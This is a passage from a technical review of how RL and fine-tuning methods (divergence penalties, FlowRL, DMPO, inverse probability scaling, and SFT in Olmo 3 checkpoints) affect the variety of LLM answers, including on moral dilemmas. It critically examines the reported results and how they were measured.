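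Wang and colleagues trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on the HH-RLHF conversations with several divergence penalties. Reverse KL gave 67.2% accuracy on the preference pairs and Jensen–Shannon gave 66.8%, with almost no difference in variety. With forward KL, the share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 0.151 to 0.210, but accuracy fell to 54.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A divergence halfway between the two KLs gave most of the extra variety (0.206) with 61.7% accuracy. Forward KL may have produced more variety partly because the model had learned little about the raters' preferences.

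The same equation shows that answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model under any of these penalties, including the two KLs. In RLVR, the choice of penalty therefore affects how much probability wrong answers keep, but not the proportions among correct ones. If a run with a different penalty balances correct answers better than the reference model did, the penalty's target can't be the reason. Likewise, if a run preserves variety that reverse KL would have lost, the improvement must come from how training approached the target.

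### FlowRL and the meaning of "distribution matching"

Papers on reasoning models have since adopted the phrase "distribution matching" for methods that aim at quite different distributions. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, describe their method as a shift from maximising rewards to matching the reward distribution. The target is

π_ref(y) exp(b r̂(y)) / Z

where r̂ is the reward after the same kind of rescaling within a group that GRPO uses, and b is 15. (The paper writes b as β, but it multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to a KL weight of 1/15, or about 0.067.) This is the optimum of ordinary reward training with a KL penalty and rescaled rewards. Zhu and colleagues also fit it with reverse KL, because they can sample from the policy but not from the target. Neither the form of the target nor the divergence is new.

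The loss function is different. For each sampled response, FlowRL squares the gap between the two sides of the target equation in logarithms:

[log Z + log π(y) − b r̂(y) − log π_ref(y)]²

A small additional network learns log Z for each prompt. If the samples come from the current policy, the average gradient of this square with respect to the policy is twice the gradient of the reverse KL, so the two objectives move the policy in the same direction. The idea comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), developed to sample objects such as molecules in proportion to a reward.

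With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the logarithms became so large that training was unstable. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide log π and log π_ref by the length of the response. They treat this as a form of reward shaping, but it also changes the target. Setting the modified square to zero gives

log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] = |y| (b r̂(y) − log Z)

where |y| is the number of tokens. Between two responses of 200 tokens, a given reward gap now shifts the log-odds by 200 times as much as in the original formula. If the policy could reach this optimum, it would be far more concentrated than the target that the paper presents.

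A 32-billion-parameter model trained with FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO. With a seven-billion-parameter model, FlowRL's average was about three points higher than GRPO's, but it scored ten points lower than GRPO on one of the six. FlowRL also beat the other methods on three programming benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini graded the variety of solutions to competition problems and gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score.

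FlowRL's gains in mathematics are substantial for the larger model, but they are hard to attribute to distribution matching because implementation details also have a large effect. Removing a correction for slightly outdated samples cut the smaller model's average from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's 32.5%. Isolating the effect of the loss would require comparing FlowRL with KL-penalised training that uses the same rescaled rewards and a penalty weight of 1/15.

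### Why the more common answer can win a tie

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* blames neither the divergence nor the optimum but the path that training takes. It considers a policy that picks directly from a list of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The ratio of two outcomes' probabilities then changes according to

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

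where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. If two outcomes have equal and above-average rewards, the more common one grows faster, because its own probability multiplies its update.

Suppose that half of the base model's replies to the dilemma are unacceptable and earn a reward of 0, while acceptable replies earn 1 and split 60/40 between Yes and No. If we treat the unacceptable replies as a single outcome and solve the equation, the split among acceptable replies is about 83/17 when unacceptable ones have fallen to 1% of the total, and about 93/7 when they have fallen to 0.1%. This shift towards Yes happens even though Yes and No earn the same reward and there is no sampling noise. This is one possible explanation for why the model that GX-Chen and colleagues trained to output 1 or 2 so often settled on the number that was already more likely.

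The paper goes further and calls collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation, which is too strong. If every outcome has the same reward, all the a_i are zero and the exact gradient doesn't move the policy. A KL penalty also pulls the policy back towards the reference proportions, and with equal rewards the optimum of the penalised objective keeps them exactly. This pull is weak at small β, so the drift may dominate for much of a training run.

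Inverse probability scaling removes the multiplier by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the sampled group. If a group of 16 contains ten acceptable Yes answers and six acceptable No answers, each Yes earns 1.6 and each No earns 2.67. When Yes and No have equal rewards before scaling, training without a KL penalty then leads to a 50/50 split rather than the base model's 60/40.

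The researchers tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of acceptable answers, so they could count how many of them a trained model ever produced:

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These differences are large, and FlowRL found fewer of the acceptable answers than GRPO in two of the three domains, despite its better variety scores in mathematics. Among equally rewarded answers, FlowRL's target keeps the rare ones rare, whereas inverse probability scaling makes them more likely. However, inverse probability scaling is sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, different group sizes and floors on the estimated frequency gave recovery rates from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the main comparison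 uses the best of these results.

### Matching within a group of samples

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL and so remains prone to mode seeking. Their method, DMPO, builds a target distribution over each group of sampled responses, in which each response's share is proportional to exp(r/α), with no reference model. It then computes the policy's own shares within the group from each response's average log-probability per token, and adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the usual GRPO loss.

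Li and colleagues present DMPO as an approximation to forward KL. They chose squared error because the gradient of forward KL contains the factor p/π, which becomes huge for responses to which the policy assigns too little probability. This factor made forward KL noisy in the f-DPG experiments, but it also makes forward KL mass covering. If 16 responses have equal rewards and the policy's relative preference for one of them falls to zero, the forward KL is infinite, while the squared-error loss is only about 0.0003. The two measures agree closely only when the policy is already near the target. DMPO also can't restore an answer that is missing from the group.

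The main tests used optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, which have many valid solutions but few good ones. On a visual benchmark of these problems, DMPO's solutions reached 43.1% of the quality of a reference solver's, compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL. On text versions, DMPO reached 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. In mathematics, average accuracy was 44.5% with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO. Outside the training domain, DMPO improved on the untrained model by 2.3 points, only slightly more than GRPO's 2.0.

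In the visual tests, replacing squared error with Jensen–Shannon gave 38.6%, and using the matching penalty without the GRPO loss gave 38.5%, so neither version was much better than GRPO alone. Jensen–Shannon's advantage in the 2023 experiments didn't carry over here. It is also unclear whether variety explains DMPO's gains. The benchmarks score the quality of solutions, not the number of different ones, and DMPO's policy had lower entropy during training than GRPO's. Li and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as confident, structured reasoning. That may be right, but it is a surprising result for a method meant to keep probability spread out.

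### Verdicts without an answer key

The methods have different targets even in the simplest version of the dilemma, where each verdict has one response and the reference model splits 60/40 between them. The table leaves out the length adjustments in FlowRL and DMPO, and DMPO's GRPO loss.

| Method | Measure used in fitting | Target share of Yes, equal rewards | Target share of Yes, No earns 0.5 more |
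|---|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised reward training, β = 0.1 | Reverse KL | 60% | 1% |
| f-DPO with a forward-KL penalty, β = 0.1 | Likelihood of ranked pairs | 60% | 11% |
| FlowRL | Reverse KL, as a squared loss | 60% | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Inverse probability scaling, rewards 1.0 and 1.5 | None; rescales the reward | 50% | 40% |
| DMPO, α = 1 | Squared error | 50% | 38% |

The column for equal rewards applies to correct answers in mathematics and programming. Moral verdicts belong in the last column, because their learned rewards are rarely exactly equal. In that column, FlowRL does worse than ordinary training at β = 0.1, because it rescales the reward gap to about 2, as GRPO does, and then multiplies it by 15. Its success at keeping several correct solutions to a competition problem is therefore not evidence that it would keep a minority moral view.

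DMPO and inverse probability scaling have milder targets, but each has a drawback. DMPO compares average log-probabilities per token, so at α = 1 a reward gap of 0.05 between two 200-token responses means the target favours the higher-reward response by about 22,000 to 1. Inverse probability scaling works on outcomes, which suits verdicts better than scoring each wording separately, but its target still depends on the absolute size of the rewards and on how the developer divides answers into categories.

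Success is also harder to measure on moral questions than in mathematics. A model that loses a useful mathematical method will fail some problems, so accuracy over many attempts gives an indirect check on variety, but a model can lose one side of a moral dispute without failing anything. The variety scores that GPT-4o-mini gave to solutions wouldn't reliably detect this loss either, since a model could argue for Yes in ten different ways. HypoSpace's recovery rate is a better measure because it counts distinct answers, but given enough samples, a model that said No once in a thousand times would still get a perfect score for recovering both verdicts.

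The comparison of divergences for a fixed target applies more directly to moral questions, because the f-DPG gradient requires only the target probabilities, not an answer key. A developer who has already set the shares of Yes and No, as in GDC, could train a model to match them with Jensen–Shannon instead of forward KL, and could expect less noisy training when one verdict is rare. The evidence comes from small models and features such as pronouns, and the results could differ for verdicts that follow several paragraphs of reasoning.

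A developer could also try to recreate the conditions of mathematics by using a judge that scores only the quality of the reasoning. The column for equal rewards would then apply to moral verdicts too, but only if the verdict itself did not affect the judge's score.

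## Training experiments on moral and value-laden questions

*MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios, each with criteria that experts in moral philosophy wrote for judging the reasoning in a response separately from its verdict. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, turned these criteria into a reward and trained two models on it, comparing reward maximisation with distribution matching. They had expected distribution matching to do better, since a moral dilemma can have several defensible answers. It didn't, and they concluded that alignment does not inherently require methods that preserve diversity.

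### Turning a rubric into a reward

In some scenarios a person wants advice, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others an AI agent must decide what to do itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each scenario. A criterion might be that the response identifies a relevant consideration, justifies a trade-off, offers a practical way forward or avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

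Zhang and colleagues used two parts of the benchmark. The Public part contains everyday and high-stakes dilemmas like these. In the Theory part, the model must reason within a named ethical theory, such as Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism.

Their reward for a response is

r = Σ₊ w j / Σ₊ w − Σ₋ |w| j / Σ₋ |w|

where j is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, w is the criterion's weight, and the two halves of the formula cover the positive and negative criteria. The reward runs from −1 to 1. Because each half has its own denominator, the negative criteria count for as much in total as the positive ones, although the average rubric has about 21 positive criteria and only two negative ones. If the two negative criteria have equal weight, meeting one of them costs 0.5, while meeting a positive criterion of the highest weight typically adds about 0.06. If a negative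 criterion describes something that only one verdict would involve, it could therefore decide which verdict the reward favours.

GPT-5 would have been too expensive as a judge during training, so the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to reproduce GPT-5's decisions. The small model agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the Public part and 69% on the Theory part. GPT-5 is also an imperfect substitute for the experts. It did best when *MoReBench* compared possible judges with human graders, but its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed criteria against false alarms) was 77%. The reward for the Theory part was therefore quite noisy.

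### What the scores measure

The experiments trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. PPO, GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++ maximise reward. REINFORCE++ rescales rewards across a whole batch instead of within the group of responses to one prompt. FlowRL, which fits the policy to a reward-weighted target, was the only distribution-matching method. The table gives the average score of a single response.

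| Method | Public, Qwen | Public, Llama | Theory, Qwen | Theory, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO scored highest in every column, but FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in all four and REINFORCE++ in three. GRPO and DAPO both maximise reward, yet the gap between them is larger in every column than the gap between DAPO and FlowRL. Implementation details therefore seem to matter at least as much here as the choice between the two kinds of objective. DAPO also isn't a pure case of mode seeking, because it loosens the limit on how quickly an unlikely token can become more probable, a change meant to stop the policy from narrowing too early.

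The bigger problem is that an average score doesn't measure the range of verdicts. Suppose that Yes responses to the promotion dilemma earn 0.70 and No responses earn 0.68. A policy that splits 60/40 between Yes and No would average 0.692, and one that always answers Yes would average 0.70. The narrower policy scores higher, even though both verdicts are well reasoned. The test also measures expected reward, which is what the reward-maximising methods optimise, so it could hardly have shown an advantage for variety unless variety had helped the model find better answers during training.

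Zhang and colleagues also averaged the scores of eight responses per question. FlowRL did not gain from this, and they took this as evidence that its diversity didn't help. But for any policy, the expected average score of eight samples equals the expected score of one. A varied policy would benefit if the measure were the best score among the eight responses, or the number of distinct verdicts.

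*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, a conference version of the study for ICML 2026, describes the small judge as supporting both training and evaluation. If the same judge gave both the rewards and the final scores, part of each gain may come from exploiting its errors. Length may also have contributed to the gains. *MoReBench* reports that longer reasoning tends to meet more criteria, so it offers a length-corrected score, but the training reward is not corrected for length.

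FlowRL is also a poor choice to represent distribution matching here. It uses reverse KL, and its target distribution is extremely narrow whenever one verdict receives noticeably more reward than another. A method such as GDC, with a fixed target share for each verdict, would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

### Why the best answers looked alike

To explain the result, Zhang and colleagues compared high-scoring moral answers with high-scoring answers to mathematics problems. They took 500 responses per question, converted each into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning), and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using t-SNE. Across the six questions they show, the mathematical answers formed several separate clusters, while the moral answers were concentrated in one region. They inferred that moral reasoning has fewer distinct kinds of good answer, which would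 suit mode-seeking methods.

The two rewards could produce this pattern on their own. A mathematics checker tests the final answer but not the method, whereas the moral rubric lists the considerations a good response should contain and, in principle, leaves the verdict open. Two excellent responses to the promotion dilemma would both discuss the colleague's lost credit, loyalty to the friend and the risk of retaliation, even if one answered Yes and the other No. Their embeddings would probably be close, since an embedding reflects the subject of a text more than its conclusion.

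The embedding model makes this worse because, by default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 uses only about the first 200 words of a text. If a long response gave its verdict at the end, the plot may not have reflected that verdict at all. t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together, also doesn't preserve cluster sizes or the distances between clusters, so a cluster's apparent tightness is weak evidence. If the responses came from models already trained on the rubric, the clustering could be a product of training rather than a property of moral questions.

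The paper's main example looks at recommendations. A brand sends a fashion blogger an unreleased dress and offers career opportunities in exchange for a positive review, but the dress is poor. Zhang and colleagues show two responses each from FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. All six describe the situation, list the pros and cons of the two options, and recommend writing an honest but constructive review and contacting the brand privately.

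The six responses agree on a verdict, but they are too few to establish how common such agreement is. If each model gave a different recommendation 20% of the time, all six would still agree in about a quarter of such comparisons. The example also omits the untrained models, which might have recommended the same thing. Honest feedback delivered tactfully is a compromise most people would probably accept.

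The rubrics themselves may encourage this form of answer. In the benchmark's survey of released models, Claude Opus 4.1 met 32% of the criteria for a helpful outcome, compared with 68% for GPT-5. The researchers found that the Claude models' reasoning often contained a detached analysis and a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. So a response gets a higher reward if it surveys both sides and then gives a definite plan, and training on that reward should teach every model the same outline.

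It is harder to tell whether the rubrics also favour particular verdicts. *MoReBench* includes a test in which experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two groups of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance (p = 0.56), and the researchers took this as evidence that the rubrics favour neither side. However, the conclusions in the first group were assigned at random. If every rubric gave one verdict 0.20 more than the other, the favoured verdicts would be scattered across both groups, and the two averages would still be about equal. The test would therefore miss the kind of bias that matters in training, where the model responds to each dilemma separately. To detect it, researchers would need to compare scores within each case, using several arguments for each verdict.

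DAPO has no KL penalty, so even a small, consistent bias in the judge's scores could eventually push the model towards one verdict, although noise in the scores may slow this down.

The ICML version draws a narrower conclusion than the original paper, and one that is much easier to defend. It states that the results do not mean diversity is unimportant, and that researchers should examine the rewards the evaluator actually gives to find out whether a task needs diversity-preserving training. The experiment shows that models can improve on these rubrics without a method designed for diversity, but the researchers didn't count verdicts before and after training, so we can't tell whether any were lost. For a single dilemma, about 350 responses from the model before training and another 350 after would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift in verdicts from 60/40 to 70/30.

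### Dilemmas that rule out a compromise

Compromises like the blogger's can hide a disagreement, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a way to exclude them. The researchers took dilemmas from literature, including *Les Misérables*, and wrote out the conflicting duties in logical form. A program called a satisfiability solver verified that no action could fulfil all the duties in a dilemma. The model wrote arguments about these dilemmas and judged them in a tournament. Reinforcement learning rewarded the arguments that won.

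According to the paper, this training makes models decisive but easily swayed. Greater decisiveness isn't always a loss, because part of the spread in a model's answers can come from the wording or order of the options. Training that removed this sensitivity would narrow the spread without removing a considered position. But if a model is still easily swayed, its decisiveness doesn't show that it settled on a view for good reasons.

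*MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason according to whichever moral framework it is given. Such a model could give one verdict under each framework and still express several positions overall, so researchers would have to measure variety across frameworks. Each dilemma in the training data offers two actions, and the second conforms to the three frameworks in only 41%, 25% and 28% of cases, well below the rates for the first. Unless training shuffles the order, a model could earn a fair amount of reward by favouring the first action whatever the framework.

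### Keeping or removing disagreement among raters

Rubrics replace the judgements of ordinary raters with those of experts. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary raters and varied how they handled disagreements between them before training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters on average, and they disagreed to some extent in 85% of cases.

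The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models, with one to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater at random | −0.146 |
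| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

The results support the first claim better than the second. Averaging erases disagreement as thoroughly as majority voting, since both reduce each response to a single rating, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Unlike majority voting, both of these methods let every rater's judgement affect the result. Majority voting is also crude with so few raters, because three people choosing among five points may well pick three different ones, and two people who disagree always tie. The researchers broke ties at random, so in those cases majority voting amounted to picking one rater, which may explain why those two methods performed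 so similarly. The version with only unanimous cases may have performed poorly simply because it had far fewer examples.

Coarser ratings also lost information. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a binary one. In a separate comparison that trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. GRPO and related algorithms made large gains on the moral rubrics, but those experiments differ too much from this one to rank the algorithms. GRPO learns from responses the model has just written, which no participant had rated, so its success depends on a reliable way to score new text.

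The results also depended on who gave the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The way disagreement was handled affected toxicity much more than the raters' gender did. Members of each group also disagreed a lot with one another, so a model trained on one group's ratings doesn't represent a single shared view.

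The emotional awareness scores need caution because GPT-4o-mini assigned them. Conservative and Black participants tended to rate the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. They may have recognised emotional awareness where the others didn't, so a model trained on their ratings could satisfy them and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's judgements with those of two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but it would be fairer to have each group rate the model trained on its own feedback.

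None of these measurements shows whether preserving disagreement made the models' answers more varied. The models generated their responses at a temperature of zero, which gives essentially one answer per prompt, and the prompts weren't moral dilemmas. In theory, keeping every rating is necessary but not sufficient for a spread of answers proportional to the raters' views, because DPO with a small β still amplifies any majority.

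## Comparing checkpoints: which training stage removes the variety

Developers usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each training stage. Sampling answers to the same questions from every checkpoint can show which stage removes the variety. The early comparisons included only a base model and a finished assistant, so they could show that variety was lost but not at which stage.

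### Survey answers before and after alignment

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses questions from Pew Research's American Trends Panel to compare language models' distributions over the answer options with those of American respondents. It tests nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters. Four were base models, and the other five had been tuned with human feedback, using supervised or reinforcement learning. According to Sorensen and colleagues' summary, the tuned models resembled the public less than the base models did.

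Sorensen and colleagues then ran their own comparison with pairs of base and aligned models. They used 741 questions that respondents in both the United States and Japan had answered, taken from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national surveys. One question is whether getting a divorce is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Others are political, such as whether Barack Obama was handling the economic crisis well. The researchers read the probability of each answer letter from the model. Because a base model may not otherwise answer with a letter, they put a few worked examples before each question. They did this five times with randomly chosen example answers and averaged the five distributions.

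The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between each model's answers and those of Americans, where zero would be a perfect match. It also shows the average entropy of each model's answers, presumably in nats.

| Model pair | Alignment method | Distance before | Distance after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Alpaca | SFT | 0.38 | 0.41 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
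| LLaMA and Tulu | SFT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | Human feedback | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B and its chat version | Human feedback | 0.37 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unknown | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.24 | 0.76 |

In every pair, the aligned model was further from the American answers. Gemma 7B's distance also rose, from 0.36 to 0.52, and the aligned models were further from the Japanese and German answers too. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3.5 Turbo came closer to people's answers than its supposed base model did, but the researchers weren't sure that one model had been trained from the other.

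Even the base models matched people poorly. The distance between American and Japanese respondents was only 0.26, so Japanese respondents were a better guide to American opinion than any of the models. The base models' answers were also more spread out than people's, whose average entropy was 0.99 in the United States and 0.96 in Japan, lower than that of any base model. Some narrowing would have brought the models closer to the human spread, but most of the aligned models ended up with far less spread than people. Part of the base models' spread may also come from the averaging, since a model that copied letters from the examples would look undecided once the researchers averaged its answers over five different sets of examples.

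Sorensen and colleagues also shuffled the answer labels at random, which keeps each model's entropy but removes any information about which answers people prefer. With shuffled labels, Llama 2 13B's distance to American answers rose from 0.51 before alignment to 0.67 after, the same increase of 0.16 as without shuffling. In the other four pairs, the increase was larger with shuffled labels. This suggests that the aligned models were no worse than the base models at identifying the popular answers, and that they matched people less well because they put too much probability on a few options.

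Two of the fine-tuned models in these pairs, Alpaca and Tulu, are described in a table caption as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) models, but the appendix lists only instruction fine-tuning, a form of SFT, for both. Tulu's entropy is about half of LLaMA's and close to that of the Llama 2 chat models, so a model can lose this much variety without any training on rewards or preferences. Alpaca had the same base model and the same kind of training but lost far less, which suggests that the fine-tuning data is part of the explanation.

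### Thirteen checkpoints from one base model

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, release a checkpoint after each training stage. This allowed Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, to trace the loss of diversity stage by stage. They studied 13 checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters, all descended from one base model along three lines of training, which they call lineages.

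The Think lineage produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The next stage, DPO, used about 200,000 preference pairs. Reinforcement learning followed, using a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

Models in the Instruct lineage answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT started from the Think SFT model and used 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

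The researchers tested every checkpoint on 15 tasks, covering summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and what they call value pluralism. They drew 16 responses to each prompt, with up to 500 prompts for most tasks, and removed any written reasoning before measuring how much the final answers varied. They used four main measures:

- Lexical variety counts distinct word sequences, adjusted for length.
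- Semantic distance converts each response into an embedding and averages the cosine distance over all 120 pairs of responses.
- The Vendi score turns the same embeddings into an effective number of different responses, from 1 if all 16 are identical to 16 if they have nothing in common.
- A logical score uses a classifier to judge whether sentences in one response imply or contradict those in another.

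The table shows how semantic distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance. PRISM, one of the two value-pluralism tasks, consists of value-laden conversations.

| Lineage and task | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
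| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | none | none | −5 | 95% |

In both lineages that included SFT, the final model had lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, and most of the loss happened by the end of SFT. The Vendi score fell from 4.6 effective responses to 1.6. Think lost 80% on XSum, a news summarisation task, but only 48% on WildBench, the other value-pluralism task besides PRISM. Karouzos and colleagues are therefore not quite right that Think's steepest collapse was on the value-pluralism tasks.

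### How to read the stage losses

The 38% figure for Instruct's SFT reflects two rounds of SFT. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and its own SFT restored some of that loss. SFT can therefore widen a model's range of answers as well as narrow it. Karouzos and colleagues put the median recovery at 40% of what the first round had removed. On PRISM, semantic distance fell from 0.408 to 0.100 in the first round and rose to 0.141 in the second, a recovery of about 13%.

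DPO removed much more variety in Instruct than in Think, but Instruct also had more left after SFT. On PRISM, DPO removed 11% of the variety that remained after SFT in Think and 32% in Instruct. The researchers suggest that when a model has already narrowed, both responses in a preference pair lie close to its usual answer, so the updates are small. These lineages don't show how much DPO would have removed if it had come first. The Think figures alone are therefore weak evidence that preference training is harmless, since DPO may have removed little there only because SFT had already narrowed the model.

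RL-Zero's high retention is also hard to interpret, because these models hardly improved, and a method that barely changes a model will preserve most of its variety. The base model solved 56% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% and the final Think model solved 93%. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the RL-Zero models' responses to PRISM prompts over the base model's only 52% to 63% of the time. One longer RL-Zero run on code changed the model a great deal, raising its success on the HumanEval programming problems from under 2% to 67%, and still kept 97% of the variety on PRISM. But its reward was for code, so it put no direct pressure on answers about values.

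Reinforcement learning could remove a lot of variety where the reward does apply to the task. On GSM8K, the last stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's variety, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%. Semantic distance fell from 0.137 to 0.074 even among correct solutions, so the loss of variety wasn't just due to fewer mistakes. This stage had no KL penalty, and a correct solution earned the same reward whichever method it used. One possible explanation is the drift towards already common answers that appears in the exact gradient of expected reward.

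None of the lineages reproduces the case where training on the choices of divided human raters produces a near-certain verdict. A GPT model judged some of the preference pairs in Instruct, and the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards instead of a reward model trained on human choices. The small losses of variety at these stages are therefore only weak evidence against the claim that a small β amplifies the majority view.

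The sampling settings may also exaggerate the losses. The researchers used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, a cut-off that drops the least likely tokens once the others account for 95% of the probability. If a single token decides the verdict on the promotion dilemma and the program applies the temperature before the cut-off, as is usual, the temperature would shrink a verdict's 14% share to below 5% and the cut-off would then remove it. Training that moved the model from 60/40 to 86/14 would therefore look like a complete collapse. Karouzos and colleagues report that the base model's semantic distance was only 11% lower at their settings than at its recommended ones, but that check covers only the base model, and a narrower model is more likely to have verdicts near the cut-off.

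### Answering without written reasoning

Think's answers could have been narrow because the model reasons before answering. A long chain of reasoning might lead it to the same conclusion each time, even if its direct answers would have varied. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section before the response, so the three Think models had to answer immediately.

When the reasoning was removed, the final model's semantic distance on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 in the base model. If the reasoning alone had kept the answers similar, removing it should have made them more varied. The researchers conclude that training had changed the distribution of answers itself, and that the narrowness lies in the model's weights. The Instruct model supports this conclusion, since its training examples had no reasoning traces and its answers became just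 as narrow. The reasoning did improve the quality of the answers, as accuracy fell without it by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval.

Summarisation regained some variety with the reasoning switched off, so the claim that variety never recovered is too strong. In the final Think model, semantic distance on Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN and Daily Mail articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also became much worse. On the news articles, GPT-4.1-mini preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 50% of the time, down from 98%, so some of the regained variety may consist of bad summaries. The models had also never learned to answer after an empty reasoning section, so the test doesn't show how they would behave with that training. For PRISM, however, the evidence is fairly clear that switching the reasoning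 off isn't enough to restore the base model's variety.

### Narrow data under forward KL

These results make it harder to blame the loss of variety on reverse KL. SFT is maximum-likelihood training, so it minimises the forward KL from its example answers to the model. This direction is mass-covering, but it covers only the answers in the data. Suppose that half the example answers to questions like the promotion dilemma come from a teacher that says Yes 98% of the time, and the other half from a teacher that says Yes 90% of the time. The data are then 94% Yes. A model that fits them perfectly goes from 60% Yes to 94% Yes, and its entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.33 bits. The forward KL would heavily penalise the model for dropping the remaining 6% of No answers, but it does not preserve the base model's original 40%.

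Karouzos and colleagues offer the same explanation for Think, whose two teachers they describe as covering a restricted region of the possible outputs. This is an inference, because they didn't measure how varied the teachers' answers were or train on the same examples with a different objective. They also found that the PRISM prompts shared no long word sequences with the SFT data, so the teachers had probably not answered these prompts. The model must have generalised a narrower way of answering from other examples, and the simple calculation above can't predict how far it would generalise.

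The comparison between Think and Instruct is also weaker evidence for broad data than it first appears. The researchers recommend using more teachers with more diverse training, but the three teachers they name for Instruct all came from one company, while Think's two came from different developers. Instruct's data also included examples of calling software functions and left out the reasoning traces. Any of these differences could have helped restore variety. On PRISM, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the trained model's responses to the base model's 92.5% of the time before the second round of SFT and 84.0% after it, so some of the restored variety may have come from less polished responses.

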